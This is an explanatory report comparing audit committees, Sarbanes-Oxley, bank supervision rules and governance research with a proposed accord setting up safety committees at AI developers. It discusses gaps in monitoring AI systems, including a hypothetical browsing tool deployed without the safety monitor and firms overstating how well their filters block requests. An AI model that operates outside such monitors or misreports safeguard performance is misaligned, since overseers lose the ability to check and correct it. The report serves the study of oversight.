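Exchange rules exempt controlled companies from having to have a majority of independent directors on the board and independent committees for executive pay and board nominations. Meta is a controlled company because Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes.

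These exemptions do not apply to the audit committee. Rule 10A-3 has its own list of exemptions, which includes foreign governments and some foreign companies with a separate board of auditors, but not controlled companies. Meta therefore needs an audit committee made up entirely of independent directors, so Zuckerberg cannot serve on it.

The independence rule keeps a controlling shareholder and anyone on the company's payroll off the audit committee, but it does not protect a member's seat. The controlling shareholder elects the whole board, including the committee's members, and can replace a director who becomes troublesome. At a controlled company, this weakness would affect a safety committee at least as much, because no exchange rule requires such a committee or limits who may sit on it.

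When a company first lists, only one member of its audit committee has to be independent. A majority must be independent after 90 days, and every member after a year. An AI company that went public could spend its first 90 days with an audit committee made up mostly of insiders or major investors.

### What executives have to sign

Section 302 of Sarbanes-Oxley requires the chief executive and the chief financial officer to personally certify each periodic financial report. They state that they have read it, that to their knowledge it contains no important false statement, and that they are responsible for the company's controls and have evaluated them. They also state that they have told the auditor and the audit committee about every serious control defect, and about any fraud, however small, by managers or by employees with a significant role in the controls.

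This last statement makes it riskier for executives to withhold information from a committee. At the imaginary AI company from the previous section, engineers launched a browsing tool without connecting it to the monitor. If the chief executive knew about the gap and had to sign a similar certificate about safety controls, they would have to report the gap to the committee or sign something false. Another part of Sarbanes-Oxley, section 906, allows fines of up to $5 million and prison terms of up to 20 years for executives who wilfully certify a false financial report. The accord does not require anyone at the company to certify anything about its controls.

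Section 404 requires management to report each year on whether the company's internal control over financial reporting is effective. At larger companies, the external auditor must also give its own opinion on this. The company publishes both, so investors can see whether management and the auditor disagree.

These reports cover only controls that affect the accounts, so an auditor could correctly give an AI company a clean opinion under section 404 even if the company's safety monitor failed every day.

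### When a defect becomes a material weakness

The most serious grade that auditors give to control defects is a material weakness, which is a defect or combination of defects that leaves a reasonable possibility that the company's controls will not prevent or detect a material misstatement in the accounts in time. A misstatement is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The next grade down is a significant deficiency, which still deserves the attention of the people who oversee financial reporting. The audit committee hears about both, but the company normally has to publish only material weaknesses.

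Whether a defect is a material weakness depends on the errors it could allow, whether or not they have happened. Suppose a manufacturer makes a yearly profit of $100 million, and an error of $5 million would matter to investors. Its auditors find that a sales manager overrode the accounting software five times and moved $400,000 of profit into the wrong year. If the software allows overrides only on small sales, and someone in finance reviews each one in January, a $5 million error is very unlikely to go undetected, so the defect is probably minor. If anyone in sales can override any sale and nobody reviews the overrides, the same five cases suggest a material weakness, even though the actual error was only $400,000.

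If a company has even one material weakness at the end of the year, management must report that internal control is not effective, however well the other controls work.

An AI company could adopt the same structure. A defect would count as a material weakness if it left a reasonable possibility of a model causing some specified harm before anyone noticed. Auditors would then judge the unmonitored browsing tool by what agents could have done in those sessions. The head of product could not dismiss the defect by saying that nothing had happened yet.

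The hard part is defining material harm. Accountants can measure an error in money and have decades of practice in deciding how large an error investors would care about. AI auditors would have to decide whether, for example, an agent that enters another company's test server without authorisation has caused material harm. If a company doesn't set the threshold before the first awkward finding, it will be tempted to set it just high enough to exclude that finding.

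### The PCAOB and the auditor's independence

Before 2002, US audit firms mostly reviewed one another. Sarbanes-Oxley created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit supervised by the SEC and funded by fees from listed companies and brokers. The PCAOB writes the standards for audits of listed companies, inspects the firms that do these audits, and can fine firms or bar them from the work.

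The PCAOB inspects audit firms with more than 100 listed clients every year, and the rest at least once every three years. Inspectors choose some of the firm's audits, read the working papers and assess whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion. An auditor can fail for having too little evidence even if its opinion turns out to be right. The PCAOB publishes part of each inspection report without naming the clients. It keeps its criticisms of the firm's quality control private if the firm fixes the problems within a year.

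Brundage and colleagues propose a similar body for AI audits. It could check whether an evaluator who "found no evidence" of a dangerous ability had looked hard enough, which a safety committee now has to judge for itself.

Sarbanes-Oxley also limits what an auditor may sell to the company it audits. The firm may not design the client's financial systems or run its internal audit, and the audit committee must approve other services in advance. The partner in charge must also hand over the audit after five years. The accord has no such limits. A consulting firm could build an AI company's monitoring system for a large fee and then, as the accord's external auditor, assess whether the system works.

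The PCAOB is not politically secure. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished it and moved its duties to the SEC. The Senate dropped the provision.

### Audit committees at banks

Banks are a closer model for AI companies in one respect, because the main audit rule covers them whether or not they are listed. Congress called for the rule in a 1991 law on identifying early where banks' financial management needs to improve. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, implemented it as Part 363 of its regulations, *Annual Independent Audits and Reporting Requirements* (eCFR).

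Requirements for banks increase with their assets. A bank with at least $1 billion in assets needs a yearly external audit and an audit committee of outside directors, a majority of them independent of management. At $5 billion or more, every member must be independent of management, executives must assess the bank's controls over financial reporting, and the auditor must report on that assessment. Above $5 billion, the committee must also include members with banking or financial expertise, have access to its own lawyers, and exclude the bank's large customers. A similar exclusion at an AI company might keep out an executive from the cloud provider that resells its models.

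The committee appoints, pays and oversees the auditor, as in listed companies. Part 363 then adds several rules about the auditor's reports and contract that would be cheap to copy:

- The auditor must tell the committee about any alternative way of accounting for an important item that it discussed with management, what difference the choice would make, and which treatment the auditor preferred. It must also hand over its other written messages to management. The directors can then see that there was an argument, even if management won it.
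- The contract may not protect the auditor from the bank's claims for ordinary damages, or from claims by third parties. A careless audit can therefore cost the auditor money.
- If an auditor resigns or the bank dismisses it, each side must write to the regulators within 15 days and explain why. A bank that fires its auditor for being too strict has to give a reason, knowing that the auditor will be giving one too.
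- The auditor must keep its working papers for seven years.

Part 363 also covers a problem that the accord leaves open at Google and xAI, where the parent company's board has the real authority. A parent's audit committee can replace the bank's own only if the parent's insured banks make up at least 75% of its assets, among other conditions, so a bank that is a small part of a conglomerate must have its own committee. By the same logic, an AI developer whose parent's directors mainly oversee a rocket business would need its own committee too.

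The bank must assess its controls against a recognised framework. A body of experts must have written the framework through a proper process that included wide public comment, and it must be unbiased and allow reasonably consistent measurement. The usual choice is the COSO framework, published by a group of US accounting and finance associations.

Part 363 is less strict on disclosure. Management and the auditor must report material weaknesses that remain at the end of the year, so a weakness that the bank finds in March and repairs by November need not appear in the annual report. Regulators still get a copy of the auditor's letters, including any that describe material weaknesses, within 15 days of the bank receiving them. The FDIC makes the annual report public but keeps these letters confidential.

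### Risk committees and chief risk officers

A bank's audit committee mostly checks whether the accounts are right and the controls work. Deciding how much risk the bank should accept is a different job, and the 2008 financial crisis persuaded regulators that large banks needed separate people to oversee it.

Under Regulation YY, the Federal Reserve requires large groups that own US banks to have a risk committee. The committee's only task is to oversee risk management across the group, and it must meet at least once a quarter. Its chair must be independent, and at least one member must have experience of managing risk at a large and complex financial firm. The group must also have a chief risk officer who reports to both the committee and the chief executive, so the chief executive cannot simply keep the officer's warnings from the directors.

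The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, has its own "heightened standards" for large banks. Mondaq's *OCC Proposes Higher Threshold For Applying Heightened Standards* describes the main requirement as a framework for governing risk that the bank designs and its board oversees, with written risk limits, a strategic plan covering at least three years, and rules on pay. The framework uses the same three lines as Schuett's proposal for AI developers, with internal audit reporting to the audit committee. Under the standards, directors should question and challenge management, and oppose it when its decisions would put the bank's safety at risk.

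In 2015, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, an international group of central banks and bank supervisors, published non-binding governance principles that national regulators draw on. The principles call for separate audit and risk committees at the most important banks, and for an audit committee chair who does not also chair the board or another committee. They also call for any bank that removes its chief risk officer to announce this publicly and discuss the reasons with its supervisor.

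The accord gives its committee roughly the job of an audit committee, and does not mention deciding how much risk is acceptable. An AI company could give that decision to the same directors, a separate committee or the chief executive. If the chief executive makes it, the safety committee may spend its time confirming that a monitor works as designed while the chief executive decides that a much riskier model is ready for release.

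### How examiners use internal audit

Bank examiners have a legal right to see a bank's books and records, and at the largest banks they work on site for much of the year. They read internal audit's plan, its reports and samples of its working papers. Where the auditors have done good work, examiners can use it and spend their time elsewhere. The Federal Reserve's *Internal Audit Function and Its Outsourcing* says that the overall effectiveness of a bank's internal audit affects how far the Fed can rely on it. The covering letter, *SR 13-1 / CA 13-1*, addresses this guidance to institutions with more than $10 billion in assets.

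The internal auditors therefore know that an outside examiner may reread their work. If a bank's executives persuade them to call a serious defect "minor", the examiner may notice that the evidence in the working papers doesn't match the report.

Examiners also issue their own findings. An ordinary finding is a "matter requiring attention", which the bank has to correct. In the Federal Reserve's older guidance, urgent findings are "matters requiring immediate attention", which include repeated criticisms that have become more serious because the bank did too little about them. An ordinary finding can therefore become urgent if the committee lets deadlines pass.

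If the bank still doesn't fix the problem, regulators can issue a formal order, impose fines, remove individuals from banking or restrict what the bank does. In 2018, after Wells Fargo's staff had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017 until it improved its governance and risk management. The bank agreed to replace four directors. The Fed lifted the cap in June 2025.

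Bank examiners' findings and ratings are confidential, so the public usually learns of a problem only when it leads to a formal order. The system relies on a regulator that has information the public lacks and is willing to act on it.

### What regulators changed in 2025 and 2026

Over these two years, US bank regulators made the rules apply to fewer banks and limited what examiners may formally criticise. They argued that supervisors had spent too much effort on paperwork and process and should focus on risks to a bank's finances.

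The size thresholds in Part 363 rose on 1 January 2026. According to Grant Thornton's *FDIC inflation based adjustments*, the threshold for a yearly audit doubled from $500 million to $1 billion, and the threshold for an audit of internal controls went from $1 billion to $5 billion. An unlisted bank with $3 billion in assets therefore no longer needs an auditor's report on its controls, and some members of its audit committee may now have ties to management.

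The FDIC's *Adjusting and Indexing Certain Regulatory Thresholds* presented the rule mainly as a correction for inflation, but said the Part 363 thresholds were also meant to focus on the banks that pose the greatest risk to the insurance fund. This second reason must explain much of the increase in the threshold for control audits, because US prices less than doubled between 2005, when the FDIC set the old threshold, and 2025. Most of the more than 100 comment letters came from community banks, and most supported the changes. Some commenters complained that small rural banks have trouble finding enough qualified directors for their audit committees, a difficulty that AI companies may share for other reasons. One commenter warned that changes like these, taken together, weaken the protections that control risk.

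The heightened standards may come to cover far fewer banks. In December 2025, the OCC (2025) proposed raising the threshold from $50 billion in assets to $700 billion. According to Mondaq's commentary, the number of covered organisations would fall from 31 to five. KPMG's *OCC Heightened Standards* (2026) counts a drop from 38 banks to eight, probably because some organisations own more than one bank. The OCC could still apply the standards to a smaller bank that it considered highly complex or risky. It also expects the banks it releases to keep managing risk well, according to Mondaq's *OCC Proposes To Raise Threshold For Applying Guidelines Establishing Heightened Standards*. The proposal was not among the final rules that the OCC (2026) listed from late April to the start of September 2026.

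A joint rule from the OCC and the FDIC matters more for the comparison with AI, because it changes what counts as a finding. Under OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), examiners may issue a matter requiring attention if a bank has broken a banking law. If it has not, they may issue one only for a practice that departs from generally accepted standards of prudent operation, and only if that practice has caused material harm to the bank's finances, is reasonably expected to cause such harm, or threatens material losses to the deposit insurance fund. The rule's effective date was 2 November 2026, according to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026).

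The agencies define harm by its effect on capital, asset quality, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market movements. Mondaq's *Final OCC/FDIC Rule Provides Greater Transparency And Consistency* (2026) points out that these are all the components of a bank's official rating except management quality.

Examiners can still mention a lesser weakness as a "supervisory observation", but neither the bank's board nor anyone else has to act on it. Examiners do not expect the bank to show the observation to its directors. Under a manual the OCC (2026) issued the same day, they also cannot ask for a plan to fix the weakness or track whether the bank fixed it. *Safety and soundness rule puts nonmaterial risk onus on banks* (Sanneh, 2026) interprets the rule as shifting more responsibility for managing risk to the banks themselves. This makes the audit committee more important while giving it less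 information from outside the bank.

The rule lowers the bar for a finding as a bank becomes larger, more complex or riskier, and its new definition does not apply to actions against individuals, according to Mondaq's *OCC And FDIC Overhaul Bank Supervision, MRAs, And Enforcement Framework* (2026). An executive at a small bank can therefore still be punished even if the bank was too healthy for the misconduct to threaten it.

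The OCC also softened how it enforces its findings. It will generally give a bank a chance to fix a problem before taking formal action, and will end an order once the bank has met the order's essential requirements, even if minor ones remain. It no longer treats a breach of its safety and soundness standards, which include the heightened standards, as a violation of law in itself. It also deleted an appendix on banks with persistent weaknesses. Since 2023, that appendix had listed limits on growth and forced sales of businesses among the possible responses. The OCC kept the right to take any lawful action at any time, but a bank that keeps missing its deadlines now has less reason to expect it to act.

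The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but adopted comparable standards through guidance, as Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026) notes. Its staff may now issue a finding only for a defect that, if not fixed swiftly, would create a "significant probability of significant harm" to the firm's financial condition, according to Starling, a company that follows bank supervision. A bank that discovers its own defect and promptly starts a reasonable repair will normally get only an observation, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Federal Reserve Board Clarifies and Amplifies Supervisory Operating Principles* (2026). This gives banks a good reason to look for problems and admit them. It also means fewer of the defects they find will have a regulator's deadline.

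The Federal Reserve also changed who checks that a bank has fixed a defect. Its *Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (2026) says examiners should not repeat the bank's own checks unless the bank has no internal audit or supervisors have judged that audit ineffective or unsatisfactory. An earlier version, published in November 2025, also told examiners not to keep a finding open just to see whether the fix would last.

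Supervisors avoid duplicating work when they rely on internal audit, which is reasonable if the audit team is good. But one way they find out whether a team is good is by redoing some of its tests, and here they are allowed to do that only after concluding that it is not. They can still read the team's working papers, but may not be able to tell from them that the auditors never thought to run a particular test.

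More changes are likely. In October 2026, *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision* (Berry, 2026) reported that the Fed would reorganise its supervisors into five regions and planned to raise the size at which banks face tougher standards.

### How the accord compares

The bank column describes large US banks. A bank that is itself listed must also follow the rules in the first column.

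| | Listed companies | Large banks | The accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member independence | No fees beyond directors' pay; no control of the company | All outside directors, independent of management; no large customers | "Independent", with no test |
| Required expertise | Ability to read accounts; at least one member with a financial background | Some members with banking or financial expertise; risk experience on the risk committee | None |
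| Who hires the auditor | The audit committee | The audit committee | The company, without saying who inside it |
| Audit standard | PCAOB standards | PCAOB or general US auditing standards; a recognised control framework | None yet; the companies are to coordinate on standards |
| Who checks the auditor | The PCAOB | Other audit firms through peer review, or the PCAOB | Nobody |
| Regulator's access | The SEC receives public filings and can investigate | Examiners can see records and internal audit reports; regulators receive the auditor's letters | No right of access |
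| Publication | Accounts, audit opinion and material weaknesses | Annual report with audit opinion and remaining material weaknesses; examiners' findings stay confidential | None required |
| Penalty | Loss of listing; fines; prison for wilfully false certificates | Orders, fines, removal of individuals, limits on growth | None |

The regulator's access is the most important difference because it affects all the others. At a large bank, the regulator can read the same finding as the committee and ask the following year what was done about it. Directors who might shelve the finding and executives who might rewrite it know this. Under the accord, nobody outside the company has a right to find out if management softens a finding or the committee ignores it. Penalties would be of little use without this access, since a regulator cannot punish a failure it doesn't know about.

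The second big gap is in the standards. A bank's management cannot call its controls effective if it knows of a material weakness, and it must judge them against a framework that outsiders had a chance to criticise. An AI company can still choose both the standards for judging its controls and what counts as meeting them. The signatories' work through the Frontier Model Forum could narrow this gap if the Forum published its drafts for comment and included a definition of a serious defect. Standards agreed only among the members would not meet Part 363's criteria for a framework.

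Control over the auditor matters nearly as much, but a board could establish it at a single meeting. It could give the safety committee the sole right to hire, pay and dismiss the external auditor, let the committee set its own budget, and ban committee members from taking other fees. It could also refuse contracts that shield the auditor from liability. None of this depends on Congress or on progress in AI testing. If management has hired an auditor before the committee first meets, the directors can still review the contract and replace the firm.

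Applying the expertise rules to AI companies would help less. An audit committee can manage with one or two financial specialists because its other members have usually read accounts throughout their careers, but few experienced directors have had to judge whether a test for dangerous AI abilities was hard enough.

Anyone basing AI oversight on bank supervision would also have to choose which version to copy. The browsing tool that ran without a monitor was a process defect that had not yet harmed anyone or cost the company money. Under the 2026 bank rules, an examiner who found a similar defect at a bank would have to show that material financial harm could reasonably be expected or that the bank had broken a law. Otherwise the defect would count only as an observation, and the directors might never hear of it.

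## Statistical studies of audit and risk committees

Since the 1990s, researchers in accounting and finance have compared hundreds of companies to see whether those with stronger committees also have more reliable accounts or smaller losses. Safety committees at AI companies are too new and too few for such a comparison, so the closest large-scale evidence comes from studies of audit committees at listed companies and risk committees at banks.

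### How the studies work

Researchers start with annual filings, in which US companies name their directors and describe their committees. They record what share of a committee is independent, whether any member has a financial background and how often it meets, which are roughly the features that the law and exchange rules address. They then check whether companies with these features have better outcomes, using regression to allow for other differences such as size and debt. The main outcomes are:

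- Restatement: a company's public correction of accounts it has already published.
- Abnormal accruals: the part of the gap between profit and cash that normal business conditions don't explain, which may mean that managers are shifting profit between years.
- Abnormal stock return: the change in a share price around an announcement, beyond what the overall market would predict.
- Tail risk: the average loss on a bank's shares over the worst 5% of trading days in a year.

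Profit differs from cash because accountants record sales and costs when they occur, whether or not money has changed hands. They call the difference accruals. To decide how much of it is abnormal, many researchers use a formula known as the Jones model:

accruals ÷ assets = a × (1 ÷ assets) + b × (change in sales ÷ assets) + c × (plant and equipment ÷ assets)

They estimate a, b and c from companies in the same industry and year, and treat the difference between a company's actual and predicted accruals as abnormal. Suppose a company with $1 billion in assets reports a profit of $70 million and takes in $120 million in cash from its operations. Its accruals are −$50 million, mostly because its machinery lost value that year, which lowered profit but used no cash. If the formula predicts −$90 million, the company has abnormal accruals of $40 million, and its profit is $40 million higher than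 expected for its industry and sales growth.

### Independent members

Klein (2000), in *Audit Committee, Board of Director Characteristics, and Earnings Management*, applied this method to 687 yearly observations of S&P 500 companies from the early 1990s. Exchange rules on audit committees were still vague, and only 43% of the committees consisted entirely of outside directors, so committee independence varied enough to study. She counted both positive and negative abnormal accruals, because managers sometimes want to understate profit, for example to buy the company at a lower price.

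Companies whose committee had a majority of outside directors had abnormal accruals about a third smaller than other companies. (The coefficient of −0.39 is on a logarithmic scale, and e^−0.39 ≈ 0.68.) The median abnormal accrual in the sample was 4% of assets, as in the example above, so a reduction of a third would cut the $40 million to about $27 million. But companies with entirely independent committees did not have smaller abnormal accruals than companies without them.

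There are two reasons for caution about the majority result. First, Klein points out that any study of this kind also tests the accruals formula, because a bad prediction looks just like manipulated profit. Second, when she moved the dividing line from 50% to 40% or 60% in a simpler version of the analysis, the relationship was no longer statistically significant. She concludes that a majority is the critical threshold, which is plausible because a majority can outvote the insiders. But a result that depends so closely on the choice of dividing line may also be due to chance.

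The version published two years later under the same title, Klein (2002), adds evidence from changes over time. When companies made their boards or audit committees less independent, abnormal accruals rose sharply, and the effects were largest where outsiders were in the minority. This is better evidence than a comparison between companies, since many features of a company stay the same from one year to the next. But the loss of independence may not have caused the increase, because a chief executive who is planning to inflate profits might first replace the directors who would object.

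Romano (2005), in *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance*, reviewed 16 studies to see whether fully independent audit committees, which Sarbanes-Oxley requires, work better than committees with only a majority of independent members. Ten studies found no benefit, one had mixed results and five found a benefit. She judged three of those five unreliable because of flaws in their methods. She concluded that Congress had imposed a rule the evidence didn't support, and that companies should be able to opt out of it.

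Romano's count is good evidence against a large benefit, but it can't rule out a modest one, which many studies are too small to detect reliably. If full independence did help, but each study had a one-in-three chance of detecting this, we would expect about 11 of the 16 to find no benefit, which is close to what she reports. Her review also doesn't support committees dominated by insiders, because the studies she cites have mixed results on whether a majority of independent directors is better than a minority.

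### Financial expertise and meetings

Romano found somewhat stronger evidence for expertise than for independence. In a few studies, having a director with financial expertise mattered more for the quality of the accounts than having a fully independent committee. Yet Sarbanes-Oxley made only independence compulsory.

*Audit Committee Characteristics and Restatements* (Abbott, Parker and Peters, 2004) compared 88 companies that had restated their annual results, without any allegation of fraud, with similar companies that had not. The study started with companies that had restated because restatements are uncommon and a random sample would contain few of them. Restatements were less common where the audit committee was independent, where it was more active and where at least one member had financial expertise.

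Other researchers have had trouble reproducing this pattern. *The effect of audit committee performance on earnings quality* tested the size, independence, expertise, activity and share ownership of committees, and reported fewer restatements at companies with larger committees. Five independent tests at the 5% level have about a 23% chance (1 − 0.95⁵) of producing at least one significant result even if none of the features has an effect, so this isolated finding is weak evidence until someone replicates it.

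Meeting frequency is especially hard to interpret. A committee may meet ten times a year because its members are diligent or because the company is in trouble.

Some researchers measure how investors react to a new committee member rather than whether accounting failures follow. DeFond, Hann and Hu (2005), in *Does the Market Value Financial Expertise on Audit Committees*, measured abnormal stock returns over the three days around the appointment of 702 outside directors to audit committees before Sarbanes-Oxley took effect. Share prices rose when the new member had an accounting background, but not when the member's financial experience was broader, such as running a company. The trade magazine CFO put the average gain from accounting expertise at 1.3%, or $13 million for a company worth $1 billion.

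The gain also depended on the company. DeFond and colleagues concluded that expertise improves governance only when both the expert and the company have the characteristics needed to use it effectively. An accountant on a weak board may notice a problem but be unable to act on it.

*Market reaction to voluntary announcements of audit committee appointments* also found, in 136 announcements from 1990 to 2001, that share prices rose when new members had financial expertise. Most of the announcements came from small companies. All were voluntary, and a company is more likely to publicise a director it expects investors to like. Neither study shows that the experts were useful once appointed. Investors may have expected better oversight, or taken the appointment as a sign that the company had nothing to hide.

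Expertise became harder to study once companies had to disclose whether they had a financial expert. *Corporate directors don their green eyeshades* (Governance Intelligence, 2005), citing the recruitment firm Spencer Stuart, reported that the share of S&P 500 boards naming at least one financial expert rose from 21% in 2003 to 91% in 2004. The number of named experts rose from 146 to 832. Some were new recruits with accounting backgrounds, but directors can't have learned that much in a year, so many boards must have applied the label to existing members. Because nearly every large company claims an expert, researchers and investors can no longer use the label to tell a strong committee from a weak one.

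### Well-run companies choose good committees

Companies choose their own directors, which weakens all of these comparisons. A company with honest executives and careful accountants will probably have few restatements whoever sits on the audit committee. It may also be happy to appoint a demanding expert, because it has little to fear from one.

Companies with experts on their committees can have fewer restatements even if the experts don't prevent any, as an invented example shows. Suppose 5% of 100 well-run companies restate their accounts, and 15% of 100 badly run ones do. Experts sit on the committees of 80 of the well-run companies and 20 of the badly run ones, and have no effect. Seven of the 100 companies with an expert restate (four well run and three badly run), compared with 13 of the 100 without one (one well run and 12 badly run). A researcher who couldn't observe how well each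 company was run would find about half as many restatements at companies with experts.

Companies choose their committees in ways that could produce such errors. Klein (2002), in *Economic determinants of audit committee independence*, found that audit committees were more independent at companies with larger and more independent boards, and less independent at companies with strong growth opportunities or several years of losses. A loss-making company also has more reason than most to manipulate its profits. Researchers can adjust for losses and growth, which appear in the accounts, but not for a chief executive's honesty.

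Some researchers check their own data for signs of the problem. Romano describes a study by Agrawal and Chadha, who found that expertise, but not independence, was associated with fewer restatements. They reasoned that if the explanation were that well-managed companies attract experts, companies with an expert should also have better operating results. They found no such difference and concluded that the lack of an expert led to restatements. This helps a little, but operating results are a crude measure of good management, since a company can sell its products well and still be careless with its accounts.

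A change in the law offers a better test because it forces some companies to change their committees. Sarbanes-Oxley required companies that still had insiders on their audit committees to replace them. Researchers can compare the change in outcomes at these companies with the change at other companies over the same period, a method known as difference-in-differences. Suppose restatements fell from 10% to 6% at companies that had to replace insiders, and from 8% to 5% at companies that already complied. The first group improved by four percentage points and the second by three, so the best estimate of the effect of replacing insiders is one percentage point. The comparison removes the effect of anything that affected all companies equally, such as a stronger economy.

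Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010), in *When Are Outside Directors Effective?*, used these rules to study company performance. When companies had to add outside directors, performance improved if information about the company was easy to get and got worse if it was hard to get. These effects could cancel out in an average over all companies.

Sarbanes-Oxley is not an ideal experiment, however. It also introduced certification by executives, new audits of controls and a new regulator for auditors, which may have affected badly run companies more than others. The stock exchanges had already moved to fully independent committees in December 1999, though they let boards make an exception for one director. Companies that still had to change in 2002 were therefore probably unusual. Some scholars doubt that the board rules achieved much, including researchers at the University of Michigan, who argue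 that US rules put too much faith in independent directors and too little in shareholders. MFDF, an association of mutual fund directors, summarised their paper in *Academic Study Finds Sarbanes-Oxley Reforms had Limited Effects on Corporate Governance* (2017).

### Risk management at banks before the 2008 crisis

Bank studies are closer to AI safety in one way, because they concern rare, large losses. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, a paper published in the *Journal of Finance* the following year, studied 72 listed US bank groups that held 78% of the banking system's assets. They built an index of the strength of each bank's risk management from six facts:

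- whether the bank has a chief risk officer;
- whether that officer is an executive officer of the bank;
- whether the officer is among the five highest-paid executives;
- how the officer's pay compares with the chief executive's;
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee has banking or finance experience;
- whether the committee meets more often than the average for all the banks.

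The study included the risk officer's pay as a rough measure of power, on the theory that traders are less likely to overrule a well-paid officer. In about 69% of the yearly observations, no independent member of the risk committee had worked in finance.

Banks that scored higher in 2005 and 2006 had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans, higher profits relative to assets and better stock returns during the financial crisis in 2007 and 2008. From 1995 to 2010, banks with a higher score in one year also tended to have lower tail risk in the next, after adjusting for size, funding and other differences. Without these adjustments the relationship was not statistically significant, partly because large banks tend to have both more elaborate risk management and riskier businesses.

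Ellul and Yerramilli address the selection problem that a cautious bank might both avoid risky investments and hire a powerful risk officer, who would then get credit for the bank's caution. They found some support for this, since banks with high tail risk in 1998, the year of the Russian financial crisis, had weaker risk management over the following decade and didn't strengthen it any more than other banks did. They therefore compared each bank with itself in other years, which removes any permanent difference in culture, and ran further tests for changes in a bank's appetite for risk. They conclude that such changes can't entirely explain their result, but say it is very difficult to separate causation from selection here.

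Four of the six items in the index are about the chief risk officer, so the study is more informative about that executive's standing than about the board committee. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) reached a similar result for the reporting line. According to the summary of their work in *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019), banks whose chief risk officer reported to the board had better stock returns in 2007 and 2008, but having a risk committee made no difference. Hines and Peters (2015) studied financial companies that voluntarily set up risk committees between 1994 and 2008 and concluded that the effect was largely symbolic.

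Financial expertise looks less helpful in studies of banks than in the accounting studies. Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2014) found that banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the crisis. Directors work for shareholders, who may want more risk. Someone who understands a complicated security can see how to profit from it as well as how it might fail. Ellul and Yerramilli also found that banks with more financially experienced directors had weaker risk management by their index. They suggest that a bank may build strong internal controls to make up for its board's lack of experience.

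Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017) found that banks that hired a risk officer later made more use of risky derivatives. They attribute this to "moral licensing", in which people who have done something responsible feel freer to take chances.

### When the law required risk committees

After the crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required listed bank groups with at least $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee. The Federal Reserve added a requirement for a chief risk officer at $50 billion. Some banks already had both, so the law created a natural experiment much like the one at listed companies in 2002. Balasubramanyan and colleagues studied this experiment using data on 94 banks from 2005 to 2015.

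The study compared 14 banks that had to create a risk committee with 38 that already had one. Its main measure of risk was the volatility of a bank's daily stock returns. Risk fell sharply in both groups after the law. It fell slightly more at the 38 banks that had no new committee, though the difference was not statistically significant. Looking only at the 14 banks would therefore have made the new committees seem much more effective than the comparison suggests.

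For chief risk officers, the study compared four banks that had to appoint one with 19 that already had one. Risk at the four banks rose by about 23% of the typical level, relative to the other 19. This is probably an artefact of the financial crisis, because volatility at the 19 banks jumped more in 2008 and 2009 and so fell more afterwards. When Balasubramanyan and colleagues left those two years out, the increase was no longer statistically significant.

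They also compared banks just above the $10 billion threshold with banks just below it, since a bank with $11 billion in assets should otherwise be much like one with $9 billion. They again found no effect from the committee. They couldn't do the same for risk officers because only three suitable banks were near the $50 billion threshold.

Balasubramanyan and colleagues overstate their findings when they say their results "strongly indicate" that forcing a bank to have a risk committee doesn't make it safer. Their sample of 14 banks could easily miss a moderate benefit. But the study does undermine the idea that creating a committee is enough to reduce risk noticeably. The researchers suggest that some banks may have set up a committee without giving it any power. Others may have examined their risks more closely and decided they could take more, while still others took less, so average risk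 didn't change.

The study also had to leave out some of the most important requirements, because the researchers could not judge from public filings whether committee members understood risk management or whom the risk officer really reported to. They could check only whether the committee was separate from other committees, had an independent chair and met every quarter. The average number of times the word "risk" appeared in a bank's filing rose from 170 in 2005 to 322 in 2015, but the researchers note that this could have been window dressing.

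Their result is compatible with Ellul and Yerramilli's, because they measured whether a committee or officer existed, while Ellul and Yerramilli mostly measured how much standing the officer had. Together the studies suggest that a risk officer's power matters more than whether a bank has a risk committee or officer at all. The evidence on power is less rigorous, though, since no law has forced banks to pay their risk officers more.

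### Applying the results to AI companies

Researchers couldn't carry out a similar study of AI companies, even if the companies published everything about their committees. Suppose each company has a 5% chance of a serious safety failure every year, and a good safety committee would halve it. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, a study would need about 900 company-years of data from companies with good committees and another 900 from companies without them. The six signatories of the accord produce six company-years per year, so the study would take about 300 years.

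There would also be no proper comparison group. All six signatories plan to have a committee, so nobody will see what they would have done without one. If incidents fall in 2027, the cause could be the committees, better monitoring software or a delay in releasing the riskiest models. A law that applied only to companies above a certain size could in principle create a natural experiment, as Dodd-Frank did, but so few companies build frontier models that there might be none just below the threshold.

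Measuring the outcome is at least as difficult. A restatement is public, has a date and corrects specific figures under rules that apply to every listed company. AI companies have no comparable rules for deciding what counts as a failure or how to report it. A researcher who only counted disclosures might conclude that Anthropic, with its four reported intrusions, had worse oversight than a company that reported none, when it may only have looked harder or been more candid. An effective safety committee could well increase the number of reported incidents at first. Restatements have a milder form of the same problem, because somebody has to notice an error before the company can correct it.

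Stock prices won't help much either. Tail risk is a sensible measure for a bank, because its shareholders lose money when its loans go bad. Google's and Meta's share prices depend mostly on advertising, and might barely move if one of their models helped someone attack a hospital.

Researchers might learn more by studying smaller, more frequent failures, much as accountants use abnormal accruals because outright fraud is rare. For example, an outside tester could repeat a company's own tests of its safeguards and measure the gap between the two results. If the company claimed its filter blocked 99% of dangerous requests and the tester found 90%, the gap would be something like an abnormal accrual. The measure would have a similar flaw to the accruals formula, since a wide gap could mean either that the company had exaggerated or that the tester was unusually skilled. It would also cover only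 the failures that someone thought to test for, and nobody knows how well those predict a catastrophe.

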